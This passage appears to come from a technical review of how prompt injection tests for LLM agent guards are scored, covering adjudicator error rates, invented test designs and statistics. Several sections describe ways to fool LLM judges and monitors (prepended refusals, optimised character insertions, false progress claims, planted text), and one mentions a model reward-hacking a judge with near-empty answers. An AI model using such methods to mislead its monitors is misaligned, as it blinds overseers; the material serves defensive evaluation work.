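The correction is useless for a poor adjudicator. Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from Im's figures for task correctness, with failed tasks in place of successful attacks. GPT-4.1 mini, reading full transcripts without the policy, had a sensitivity of about 0.11 and a specificity of 0.98. The correction's denominator is then 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 11 points in the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, also without the policy, had a sensitivity of about 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.77, so the same error becomes about two points.

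### When the guard changes the adjudicator's errors

The formula gives a misleading comparison if the guard changes the adjudicator's sensitivity or specificity and the tester uses the same values for runs with and without the guard. Suppose a guard stops no attacks, so the true success rate stays at 60%, but it lowers the adjudicator's sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.23. The measured success rate is then 0.23 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%, or 15.8%, which is nearly the same as the rate measured for the guard that lowered true attack success to 19.5%. A tester who applies the old error rates would wrongly conclude that this guard prevents about two-thirds of successful attacks.

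A guard could have this effect in several ways. It adds refusals and warnings to the record, and an adjudicator may take a message such as "transfer blocked" as proof that the attack failed, even if the agent made the same transfer by another route a few steps later. Retries lengthen the record, so a length limit like Im's may cut out the step that did the damage. If the guard stops the obvious attacks, the remaining successes will be hard to recognise, and an adjudicator built on a similar model may overlook them for the same reason the guard did.

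Im's data show that the adjudicator's sensitivity can depend on the type of failure. In the main experiment, it caught 8 of the 53 wrong decisions about changing data, but none of the 11 forbidden writes. A guard that changed the mix of failures would therefore change the adjudicator's average sensitivity, even if the adjudicator still caught the same share of each type.

The tester therefore needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for runs with and without the guard, using human labels or state checks on a sample of each. This is harder when the guard works well, because fewer attacks succeed. If 2% of attacks still succeed, 200 labelled runs will contain about four successes, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

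## When the adjudicator can be manipulated

Adjudicators make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. A prompt injection test adds another risk, because the record the adjudicator reads contains the attacker's text. If an agent opens a planted email, the harness stores that email in the record with the other tool results. The adjudicator is also a language model, so the planted text can steer it, just as it can steer the agent.

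*LivePI* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, uses GPT-5.3 as the adjudicator. It reads the full record, including tool outputs, and decides whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved its goal. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gives its adjudicator, Claude Opus 4.6, every turn of the run with the planted passage marked. The marking shows which words came from the attacker, but the adjudicator still has to read them.

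### Three causes and the direction of error

The attacker's text can lead to a wrong verdict in three ways:

- **Accidental influence.** The attacker wrote the text for the agent, but it also sways the adjudicator.
- **Deliberate influence.** The attacker wrote the text for the adjudicator.
- **Selection.** A tester or an attack program keeps the attacks that the adjudicator scored as successes, including those it scored wrongly.

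Accidental influence can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Suppose a planted email asks the payments assistant to send €400 to a new account and falsely states that someone has approved the payment. The assistant sends the money. If the adjudicator accepts the false approval, it reports that no harm was done, and a guard that was running at the time gets credit for a block that never happened. But if the assistant ignores the email, the adjudicator may treat the alarming text as proof of a successful attack. The adjudicator's instructions in *LivePI* warn against this second error, as do those in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. In *INFUSE*, noticing or quoting the planted text counts as a successful attack only if the text also affects what the agent does or decides.

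When an attacker deliberately manipulates the adjudicator, the direction of the error depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who hopes to go unnoticed wants a verdict of no harm, which makes the guard look better than it is. But a contestant who earns a prize for each successful attack wants a verdict of harm, which makes the guard look worse.

Using an adjudicator to select attacks for a benchmark can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 candidate attacks, of which only 20 work. The adjudicator detects 80% of the working attacks and wrongly marks 5% of the others as successful, so it reports 16 real successes and 49 false ones. The tester keeps all 65 as a benchmark. If the adjudicator repeats its verdicts, it will report a success rate of 100%, although only about a quarter of the attacks work.

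The effect on a guard's score depends on which runs the guard stops. A perfect guard that stops the 16 working attacks and leaves the other runs alone would appear to reduce successes only from 65 to 49. If the test scores every halted run as a failed attack, a crude guard that halts 80% of runs at random would appear to prevent 52 attacks, although only about 13 of those would have worked.

### How selection finds the adjudicator's errors

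Some attack programs use an adjudicator's score to guide their search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested one such program on chatbots. Human raters did not consistently find the responses more harmful as this program and the others it was compared with refined their attacks. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one safety scorer's area under the ROC curve was 0.64 for a similar program that did not use an adjudicator's feedback, but 0.48 for the program that did, which is slightly worse than guessing. The search may have found weaknesses in the scorer instead of in the chatbot.

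The same kind of feedback appears in agent tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses one model to write attacks, based on the results of its earlier attempts, and a second model to score how well each attempt worked. The scorer's input includes the tools the agent called and the calls the attack required, which are firmer evidence than a chatbot's reply alone, but it also includes the attack text.

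Selecting outputs for an adjudicator's approval can exploit its weaknesses even without an attacker. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment in which a language model's reward came from another model's verdicts. The model in training came to produce little except nearly empty answers with a suitable opening, because those earned the reward.

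A tester can remove most of this bias by using one scorer to find attacks and a different one, preferably a state check, to measure them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. At least one is then more likely to be a real success, but this requires more attempts and labelling.

### Gao's adversarial test

Gao tested how easily the four scorers described in the previous section could be misled into judging harmful responses "not harmful". For each scorer, Gao took the responses it had correctly identified as harmful and added harmless framing in four different ways, keeping the harmful text word for word. One way was to put a sentence of refusal before the harmful text.

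| Scorer | Responses tested | Verdicts reversed by the refusal | Reversed by at least one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 88% | 100% |

The general-purpose models had already missed many harmful responses, and the framing made them miss more. Phi-3.5-mini originally recognised 175 of the 270 harmful responses, or 65%. If every response had begun with the refusal, it would have recognised about 107, or 40%. The measured attack success rate would have dropped even though every response still contained the same harmful material.

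The classifier resisted the framing but not an attack that used its published parameters. With a small computing budget, a program that calculated which added characters would most lower the classifier's score reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts (70%). A search through ready-made framings, without those calculations, reversed only 1 of 15. Keeping a scorer's parameters private would prevent attackers from running the calculations on the scorer itself, but it may not block attacks developed on a similar public model. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, text optimised against an open model also manipulated GPT-4 in 79% of cases.

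Two people then examined 80 of the reversed verdicts. They agreed on 75, and after Gao settled the other five, all 80 responses still counted as harmful. In two of the five disputed cases, the refusal had also misled one of the annotators.

The rates for these small models are weak evidence of how often such framing would mislead a current large model. The attacker's text also reaches the adjudicator differently in agent tests. An agent's record usually includes the attacker's email or web page in full, whereas an attacker has to get a chatbot to write the words that appear in its reply.

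### What the survey of attacks on judges found

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. Eight of the 45 study attacks on the judging model itself. Some of these attacks corrupt the judge before anyone uses it. Altering 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to a favoured model. Another attack changed only the scoring instructions, which reduced the judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, but the judge still performed well on the benchmark used to validate it. A tester who revises an adjudicator's instructions therefore needs to recheck the adjudicator on cases from the actual test.

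Other attacks manipulate the judge through the material it reads. In a 2025 study by Maloyan and Namiot, such attacks succeeded on average 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Those models are now old, and most of the work in the survey concerns judges that score the quality of an answer. This research is good evidence that many types of model share the weakness, but not of how large it is in today's adjudicators.

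### Refusals and block notices

Refusals, warnings and block notices can also sway an adjudicator, as the previous section noted, even when every one of them is accurate.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives the closest evidence on how much such statements matter. In 800 records of agents using websites, the researchers rewrote the agents' explanations of what they were doing but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case, the agent selected 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge correctly failed it. The judge passed the agent when the rewritten explanation claimed that the site had confirmed the correct date.

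False claims of progress had the largest effect. When GPT-4o or GLM-4.1V was the judge, they increased the share of failed tasks marked as passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone with no new claims increased it by 5 to 10 points. Judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed in how easily the rewrites misled them, so a good score on ordinary cases does not show that an adjudicator is hard to manipulate.

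Neither this study nor Gao's inserted a guard's block notice into an agent's record, so the size of its effect on an adjudicator is unknown. Both suggest that an adjudicator may give a written statement more weight than the evidence beside it. Block notices also appear only in guarded runs, so any effect would distort the comparison between guarded and unguarded runs. *Beyond Instruction Override* asks its adjudicator to record whether a failed call was malformed or blocked by a defence. This helps explain failures, but it also draws the adjudicator's attention to the block notice.

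### Ray's bound on manipulated judges

Ray studied the same weakness in judges that serve as guards. Ray inserted one fixed passage of 16 tokens (short pieces of text) into what each judge read, without changing the attacker's goal or its correct label. This raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 0.200 to 0.600, which means each missed 7 to 21 more of AgentDojo's 35 attacker goals. For the other three, the change was not statistically significant.

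Such a weakness builds up over a run. Ray's bound on the share of unsafe runs, given earlier, is δ + H × η, where δ (delta) is the share the calibration allows when nobody tampers with the judge's text, H is the number of steps, and η (eta) is the most an attacker can raise the miss rate at any step with a limited change to that text.

The calibration limits the miss rate at each step to δ/H. An attacker can raise it to at most δ/H + η, and summing over H steps gives the bound δ + Hη. For example, if δ is 0.05 and H is 10, an increase of two percentage points per step (η = 0.02) raises the guaranteed limit from 5% of runs to 25% (0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25).

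Ray shows that if η is smaller than δ/H, the operator can restore the original guarantee by calibrating each step to a stricter target, δ/H − η. In the example, δ/H is 0.005, so an η of 0.02 is too large. If η were 0.002, the target would be 0.003. By the standard formula for conformal risk control, the operator would need at least 333 violating examples instead of 199, and the guard would probably block more permitted actions. The operator would also need proof that η is no larger than 0.002. Testing a particular insertion can't provide that, because a different insertion might work better.

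The bound does not apply directly to an adjudicator that gives one verdict on a whole run, because there are no repeated decisions to add up. If manipulation lowers the adjudicator's sensitivity by η, the measured attack success rate falls by η times the true rate. With a true rate of 40% and an η of 0.20, the measured rate falls by 8 percentage points. Ray's measured increases do not carry over either, because the judges saw a short instruction, while an adjudicator sees a long record that may include evidence of the outcome.

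The finding that carries over is that inserted text can change a verdict while the action and the correct answer stay the same. Such text can lead a guard to allow a forbidden action or an adjudicator to leave one uncounted, and the same text may cause both errors. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks get past a guard, 30 of them because of a planted sentence that also leads the adjudicator to report no harm. Even if the adjudicator judges every other run correctly, the reported attack success rate will be 10% instead of 40%.

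### Letting a state check decide first

Planted text cannot make a fixed program report that a payment in the bank's ledger is missing. A test should therefore use a state check wherever one can determine the outcome, and use an adjudicator only for the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of scorer. Fixed programs checked each environment before it closed for evidence such as a request to the attacker's server or a change to a protected file. An adjudicator then read the record. The average attack success rate across the benchmark was 15.4% according to the programs and 19.6% according to the adjudicator, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 4% of runs.

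The higher figure may be correct. The adjudicator is instructed to count any influence on the agent's decisions, while a program detects only the effects its author specified. Part of the gap could come from attacks that changed the agent's plan without producing those effects, and part could come from false alarms. Finding out would require reading the runs on which the scorers disagree.

*LivePI* instead gives the adjudicator the state check's evidence when it is available. This may improve the verdict, but the attacker's text can still influence how the adjudicator interprets that evidence. When the state check settles the question by itself, it is safer to use its result as the verdict.

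### Showing the adjudicator less

Another remedy is to withhold from the judge any text that an attacker could have written. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. Its judges act as guards for agents that test the security of computer systems. The client sets limits, such as which machines the agent may touch, and the judge decides whether each proposed call stays within them. Five professional security testers labelled 4,897 calls from 100 recorded runs and found that 7.7% broke the limits.

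Eight models judged the calls with five amounts of context. They always saw a general policy and the proposed call. The table gives recall, cost per 1,000 calls, and F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Caldwell and colleagues also compared each human expert with the majority of the other experts, and the average F1 was 0.78.

| Additional text shown | GLM-5.2 recall | GLM-5.2 F1 | GLM-5.2 cost | Claude Opus 4.8 recall | Claude Opus 4.8 F1 | Claude Opus 4.8 cost |
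|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | $0.79 | 0.02 | 0.03 | $6.79 |
| User's request | 0.79 | 0.53 | $1.38 | 0.94 | 0.55 | $4.20 |
| Request and earlier calls | 0.87 | 0.64 | $3.22 | 0.86 | 0.59 | $9.76 |
| The same, with summaries of tool outputs | 0.86 | 0.64 | $4.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | $16.56 |
| Full record | 0.86 | 0.66 | $6.01 | 0.84 | 0.60 | $17.64 |

The user's request made the largest difference. Without it, seven of the eight judges found almost no violations, because the limits were in the request, not the general policy. Tool outputs, the usual route for an indirect attack, added little. Leaving out both the outputs and the agent's reasoning lowered GLM-5.2's F1 by about 0.02 and nearly halved its cost. Four of the eight judges had their best F1 when given only the request. Summarizing the outputs costs more than withholding them and offers uncertain protection, since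 the model that writes the summary has to read the attacker's text.

Caldwell and colleagues did not test attacks on the judges, so their results show how much performance the judges lose when text is withheld, but not how much manipulation this prevents. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences in F1 may be due to chance. Withholding text is harder when the adjudicator works after the run, because tool outputs often contain the only confirmation that a call took effect. If the tester withholds them, a state check must confirm this instead.

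Earlier calls can also contain the attacker's text, because an injected agent may copy it into call arguments that the judge reads, such as a search query or the body of an email.

### Warnings and filters

Leaving the text in and warning the adjudicator about it takes less work than removing it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such defences on judges that scored translations. An attack counted as successful if it raised a poor translation's score by more than any change in quality justified.

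| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | not applicable |
| Marks around the untrusted text | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| A warning in the judge's instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| A language model that screens the text first | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |

The last column shows the share of harmless texts that the screening model accepted and, for the other defences, how well the judge's scores on harmless texts were preserved. The defences that preserved ordinary judging barely reduced attacks, and the most protective one made most ordinary judgements unreliable. If a screen rejected a third of harmless records in a guard test, people would have to judge those records.

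Warnings worked better in *Gaming the Judge*. A prompt that told the judge not to trust the agent's explanations reduced the effect of false progress claims from 27 to 18 percentage points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The warning may have helped because the judges could compare each claim with screenshots. When judges were more resistant to false claims, they often also failed more runs in which the agent had succeeded.

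How easily a judge can be manipulated also depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that judges preferred the attacker's poor answer about 70% of the time when comparing summaries, and about 30% of the time on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. A judge is probably harder to manipulate when asked a narrow question with a definite answer, such as whether a particular address received a file, than when asked a general one, such as whether the agent behaved safely.

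### Different models for the guard and the adjudicator

If the same model serves as both guard and adjudicator, an attack that gets past the guard is likely to get past the adjudicator too. Using different models should reduce this overlap, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Wang's two adjudicators, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the agents, which audited their own plans. A model that missed an attack while auditing its own plan could therefore give that attack a favourable verdict later as adjudicator.

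Wang also tested pairing each agent with an auditor from another provider. This was the weakest of four designs, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with between 4% and 5% when each agent audited itself. Wang attributes this to blind spots that safety-trained models share, but shared blind spots should have affected both mixed pairs, and all the successful attacks in those pairs were on GPT-5.5. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 33.3% of the time with a Claude auditor and 0% when it audited itself. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 14.8% of the time when it audited itself and 0% with GPT-5.5 as its auditor. These results fit better with Claude being the weaker auditor in this test, although the groups averaged only about 28 runs each.

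Larger panels can help against deliberate manipulation. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time, while a committee of seven different models reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety scorers often make the same mistakes, which is compatible with this result. A response that is hard to classify may mislead every member for the same reason, but a planted instruction has to work on most of the committee at once. A committee of seven costs roughly seven times as much as a single adjudicator.

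### Planted cases and human review

To measure how easily an adjudicator is misled, a tester can add runs whose outcome is already known. A useful set contains pairs of runs that differ in only one respect. For example, the same forbidden transfer reaches the bank in both records, but one also contains a genuine notice that the guard blocked an earlier call. If the two verdicts differ, the notice has influenced the adjudicator. The set also needs failed attacks with alarming text, because an adjudicator that always reports that the attack succeeded would otherwise get a perfect score.

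If an adjudicator correctly reports all of 150 planted successes, its true miss rate on cases like these is probably below 2%. This result does not extend to an attacker who searches for text the tester did not think of, so a fixed set of manipulations overestimates how well an adjudicator resists such an attacker, as it does for guards.

Having people review only the runs on which two adjudicators disagree saves time but misses errors that both adjudicators make. Suppose two adjudicators score 1,000 runs, disagree on 60, and both overlook the same 10 successful attacks. Reviewing the 60 disagreements would find none of the 10. A random sample of 100 from the other 940 runs would contain about one of them on average. Random review can therefore show that shared errors are common, but it can easily miss rare ones. Planted cases can test for shared errors directly.

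Human reviewers should also see the state of the environment, not just the transcript, because a misplaced refusal misled Gao's annotators too. Hiding from them which runs had a guard would reduce bias, but this is difficult when the record contains block notices.

### What is left without the attacker's text

Suppose a tester removes the guard's notices and everything an attacker could have written or influenced: tool outputs, the agent's explanations and any free text in its calls. That leaves the policy, the user's request, the tool names, structured values such as amounts and recipients, and the final state of the environment. A program can check most of these against the rules, so an adjudicator has nothing to decide for the transfer cap and the revocation rule.

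An adjudicator is still useful for interpreting the user's own words. If the user asks the assistant to pay "the plumber who came on Tuesday", a model may have to work out which recipient the user meant. The ScopeJudge results show how much can depend on the request. Unless the attacker controls the user's input, as in a direct attack, the adjudicator can interpret the request without reading anything the attacker wrote.

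The personal-data rule is harder because the evidence is the body of the email, which an injected agent may have written to the attacker's specification. A program that searches for planted personal details will miss a paraphrase, so an adjudicator has to read the body. The tester can still withhold the agent's explanation and the guard's notices, ask only whether the text reveals the planted details, and have people label a sample of the answers. Even then, the adjudicator reads the attacker's words, so the attacker partly controls the adjudicator's error rate on this rule.

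## A worked test design and its controls

Suppose a team wants to know how well a new guard protects the email and payments assistant. The test and numbers below are invented.

The team writes 200 attack tasks and 200 benign tasks. In an attack task, the user asks for something ordinary, and a planted email or invoice is designed to make the assistant break one of its three rules. The task ends in harm if a violating action commits. For the 150 tasks about the transfer cap and the revocation rule, a state check determines whether one did. The other 50 concern the personal-data rule, so an adjudicator has to read the emails the assistant sent. The benign tasks contain no planted text, but many come close to breaking a rule. For example, one asks for a transfer that brings the day's total to exactly the €500 cap.

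### Four arms

The assistant attempts every task under four conditions, or arms:

- **No guard.** Every tool call goes ahead.
- **Log-only.** The guard records its flags, but every call still goes ahead.
- **Blocking.** The harness withholds a call when it reads a flag from the guard.
- **Block-all.** The harness receives a fixed denial for every call, whatever the call contains.

All four arms use the same model, instructions, tools and starting records. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant always behaves the same way given the same input.

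| Arm | Attack tasks ending in harm | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 120 of 200 (60%) | 170 of 200 |
| Log-only | 120 of 200 (60%) | 170 of 200 |
| Blocking | 44 of 200 (22%) | 160 of 200 |
| Block-all | 0 of 200 (0%) | 12 of 200 |

The first arm gives a value of 0.60 for q, the chance that an attack works when nothing opposes it. In the log-only arm, the guard flags 108 of the 120 working attacks before they commit, so the detection rate d is 0.90. The blocking arm alone cannot give this rate because it does not show which of the stopped attacks would have worked.

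With blocking on, the harness stops 81 of the 108 flagged attacks, so e is 0.75. The other 27 commit despite the flag, as do the 12 the guard never flagged. That makes 39 harms, or 19.5%, which matches the formula, 0.60 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75) = 0.195.

The scorers nevertheless find 44 harms. The other five occurred in tasks where the attack had failed without a guard. In each, the guard blocked a permitted call. The assistant then retried by another route, opened a planted document it would not otherwise have read, and followed its instructions. The formula cannot predict these harms because it assumes that blocking has no effect on what the agent does next.

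The block-all arm helps explain the 27 failed blocks. Its denials go through the same code as the guard's, and no harm occurs, so the harness can stop a call when it receives a clear verdict. The fault probably lies in how the harness reads this guard's verdicts. Any harm in the block-all arm would have revealed a route to the bank or the mail server that bypasses the harness. The arm also shows that the assistant can complete 12 benign tasks without using a tool, so even a guard that blocks every call would score above zero on benign tasks.

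A test with only the first and third arms would have shown attack success falling from 60% to 22%, but not why 44 harms remained. Without that explanation, the team might well have bought a better detector. Perfect detection with the same enforcement would still leave 35 harms, 30 from working attacks that commit and five from the retries. Perfect enforcement with the same detector would leave 17.

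Without the benign tasks, the test would not have shown that the guard also makes legitimate tasks fail. In log-only mode, the guard flags a permitted call in 16 of the 170 benign tasks that the assistant completes. Ten of these fail when blocking is on. The other six still succeed, because the block does not work or the assistant finds another way to complete the task. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most published evaluations of agent security report how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it flags legitimate behaviour.

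### Cases with a known outcome

All these counts depend on the scorers being right, so the team also tests the scorers on records whose correct verdict it already knows. These records are made without an agent.

To test the state check, a script writes 40 sets of transactions directly into the simulated bank. Twenty break a rule, including one in which the recipient later returns the money and one that splits a payment between two accounts owned by the same person. The other 20 comply, including a blocked attempt and a total of exactly €500. The check should report the first 20 and nothing else. Any error means the check has a bug, which the team has to fix before counting anything.

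The adjudicator will make some errors, so the team needs enough cases to estimate how many. The team writes 100 emails that reveal a personal detail and 100 that do not, and places each in two records that are identical except that one includes a genuine notice that the guard blocked an earlier call. If the adjudicator reports 90 of the 100 leaks without the notice but only 70 with it, the team has to hide the notices from the adjudicator or correct each arm's results using that arm's error rates.

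### Paired comparison

Because both arms contain the same tasks, the team can compare the outcomes task by task:

| | Harm with blocking | No harm with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm without guard** | 39 | 81 |
| **No harm without guard** | 5 | 75 |

McNemar's test uses only the 86 tasks whose outcome changed. If the guard made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, as in a coin toss. Under the exact version of the test, 86 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 81 to 5 about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

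This test needs each task's result under both guards, not just the totals. Suppose a second guard reduces the number of harmful outcomes from 44 to 36. If ten tasks end in harm only under the first guard and two only under the second, the p-value is about 0.04. If the split is 30 to 22, the totals are the same but the p-value is about 0.33, so chance could easily explain the difference.

A real assistant would not act the same way on every run, but comparing the no-guard and log-only arms would show how much the outcomes vary by chance. If five tasks were harmed only in the log-only arm, the five additional harms in the blocking arm would no longer be evidence that blocking had caused them.

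Repeating identical runs does not reveal every source of variation. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on 150 tool-calling tasks ten times each, with random sampling turned off. Only one to four tasks per model ever changed result. The researchers then reworded the requests without changing their meaning, for example by putting neutral labels around them. Average accuracy barely changed, but their figures imply that up to 4.4% of individual results differed between two wordings. They report 11 to 58 times more variation from rewording than from rerunning. That ratio is too high, because it compares the spread of single results with the spread of whole-run scores.

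### What zero harms can show

The block-all arm had no harms in 200 runs. If the tasks are an independent sample of possible attacks and the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm is

- (1 − p)^200

If the true rate of harm is about 1.5%, or one harm in every 67 runs, the chance of seeing no harms in 200 runs is 5%. Zero harms in 200 runs are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. When no harms occur, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a team that wanted to show a rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 runs without harm.

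The upper limit on the share of working attacks that get through is higher, at about 3/120, or 2.5%, because only 120 of the attacks worked without a guard. The other 80 could not have tested the block.

### Did the guard cause the difference?

McNemar's test makes chance an implausible explanation for the 81-to-5 split, but the arms might have differed in more than the guard. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied how much such differences matter by examining content-free state, their term for details of a run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence.

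Most of their experiments used 400 cases from ASB. Each case gives an agent two ordinary tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains an injected instruction. In one case, with Llama-3.1-8B playing a psychological counsellor, the attack failed in one run and succeeded in the next, although the server was set up to return identical answers to identical inputs. The only change between runs was the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random when it starts. ASB stores the tool names in an unordered collection, so the seed determined whether the agent saw the attacker's tool first or last.

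Bounite and Iklassov tested seven open-weight agents in this way. Each agent produced the same 400 verdicts when rerun with the same seed on the same server. Using a different seed changed 14.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, and 17.0% for one pair of seeds. The averages for the other six agents were between 2.3% and 9.5%. No agent's attack success rate moved by more than 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For example, Gemma-3-27B changed 7.0% of its verdicts between two seeds while its attack success rate stayed at 8.2%.

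The order of the tools caused the verdicts to differ between seeds. The researchers made 20,770 comparisons, each of the same case under two seeds. In the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds happened to produce the same order, the verdict never differed.

Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the order stable but can introduce a bias. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.5% in reverse alphabetical order to 48.2% in alphabetical order. It rose by about 6.5 points for two other agents and changed by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four. In ASB, the names of attacker tools start with a capital letter and those of ordinary tools with a lowercase letter. Computers usually sort capitals first, so alphabetical order put the attacker's tool at the top. The order also affected comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart in one order and 12.6 points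 apart in the other.

### The attribution rule

Bounite and Iklassov therefore credit a defence with an effect only if the effect is larger than anything the measured state could have produced. The rule has four steps:

1. Run both arms at two values of the state, such as two seeds, chosen in advance or at random.
2. For each arm, calculate the share of cases whose verdict differs between its two runs.
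3. Add the two shares to get the margin.
4. Attribute the effect to the defence only if the difference between the arms exceeds the margin at both values.

The rule works because each changed verdict moves an attack success rate by exactly one case. A state that changes no more verdicts than the measured one cannot reverse an effect larger than the margin, even if every change reduces the effect.

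ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered attack success by 4.5 points at one seed and 1.8 at another. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin was (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. Both drops were smaller than this margin, so under the rule neither was attributed to the defence.

The hypothetical guard would pass. Suppose the team reverses the assistant's tool list and repeats both arms. The outcome changes in 14 of the 200 tasks (7%) without the guard and in 10 (5%) with it, which gives a margin of 12 points. The guard's effect was 38 points with the original order and is, say, 35 with the new one.

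The rule does not protect against states that nobody varied or that change more verdicts than the margin allows. It also rejects some effects that are probably real. On Qwen3-32B, for example, the sandwich defence lowered attack success by 18.5 and 16.0 points. Both reductions fell short of the 21.0-point margin, although that agent's attack success rate had varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

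To detect smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov gave each case a random tool order generated from a recorded key. With the key fixed, changing the seed no longer changed any verdict. They chose their analysis beforehand, then ran both arms under the same eight new keys and averaged the results. The sandwich defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two comparisons).

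They also tested the statistics on effects of known size, which they created by making a random set of cases fail in one arm to imitate a defence. When the imitation defence had an effect of 3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, a test that averaged six keys per arm detected it in all 2,000 trials, while McNemar's test on one run per arm detected it in 29.5%. One run per arm is enough to detect an effect as large as the invented guard's, but it would often miss a small improvement.

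An evaluator may not be able to isolate the seed's effect when testing models through production APIs. Between identical runs, 13.8% of verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so any effect of the seed was indistinguishable from variation in the servers.

### Attacks that fail because the agent stops acting

The researchers applied the rule to 18 combinations of agent and defence, and attributed four decreases in attack success and one increase to the defences. All the defences changed only the agent's prompt, so none blocked a tool call. Even so, in the four decreases, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended without the agent making any tool call, which ASB counts as a failed attack.

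The largest decrease came from a warning wrapped around Mistral-Nemo-12B's task, which lowered attack success by about 26 percentage points. With the warning, the agent called a tool in 40.8% of cases, down from 94.6%, and often wrote out a plan instead of acting. Among the cases in which it called a tool, attack success fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so inaction probably doesn't explain the whole decrease. However, the agent may have stopped acting in the cases where attacks were most likely to work.

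Qwen3.5-9B showed no such improvement when the defence placed markers around the task. It called a tool in 44.2% of cases, down from 80.8%, and attacks succeeded in 26.0% of those cases, compared with 24.5% before. To detect this, a tester has to report both how often the agent calls a tool and how often attacks succeed when it does.

### The order of evidence

Input order also affects the decisions of language models that serve as guards. Bounite and Iklassov took 98 proposed tool calls from τ²-bench conversations and gave seven judges the policy, the conversation and the call in several orders. The judges could allow the call, block it or ask the user. When only the order changed, six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable judge, changed its decision on 7%. Repeating the same order changed the decision on at most 4 of 97 calls. For the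 three most stable judges, every change was between allowing and blocking.

Someone who controls how the request is put together could exploit this to get an action approved. To counter this, the researchers present the evidence in three random orders and act only if all three decisions agree. This reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of calls to at most 2%. However, the judges' three decisions did not all agree on 5–65% of calls, which would go to a human or be denied. The 98 calls were not labeled with correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

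In the invented test, the guard must receive its evidence in the same order in the log-only and blocking arms. Otherwise it might flag different calls in the two arms, and the team could mistake a change in detection for a failure of enforcement.

### Runs that measured nothing

ASB's scorer can record only success or failure, so it counts any run that breaks down as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run, although no request had reached a model.

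A partial failure is harder to notice. When Mistral-Nemo-12B's prompt contained the task markers, the server rejected up to 71 of the 400 cases. ASB reported 30.0% attack success, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% to 35.6%, though the increase was within the margin.

Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that end in a server error, a rejected request, a crash or a cut-off before any action. They exclude these runs from the attack success rate and report how many there were. A run in which the agent makes no tool call still counts as a failed attack, because the agent had the opportunity to act. In one Mistral-Nemo-12B evaluation of 400 cases, 329 were conclusive, and 120 of those were successful attacks, a rate of 36.5%. Depending on how the 71 inconclusive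 cases would have ended, the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 30.0% to 47.8%.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) also uses the label "inconclusive", but for runs in which the attack never reached the agent and the agent gave no security warning. It reports attack success both for all runs and for those in which the attack reached the agent. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts every test case that times out as a failure by the agent, so a timeout would worsen an agent's result there but improve it under ASB's scoring.

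### Defects in the benchmark

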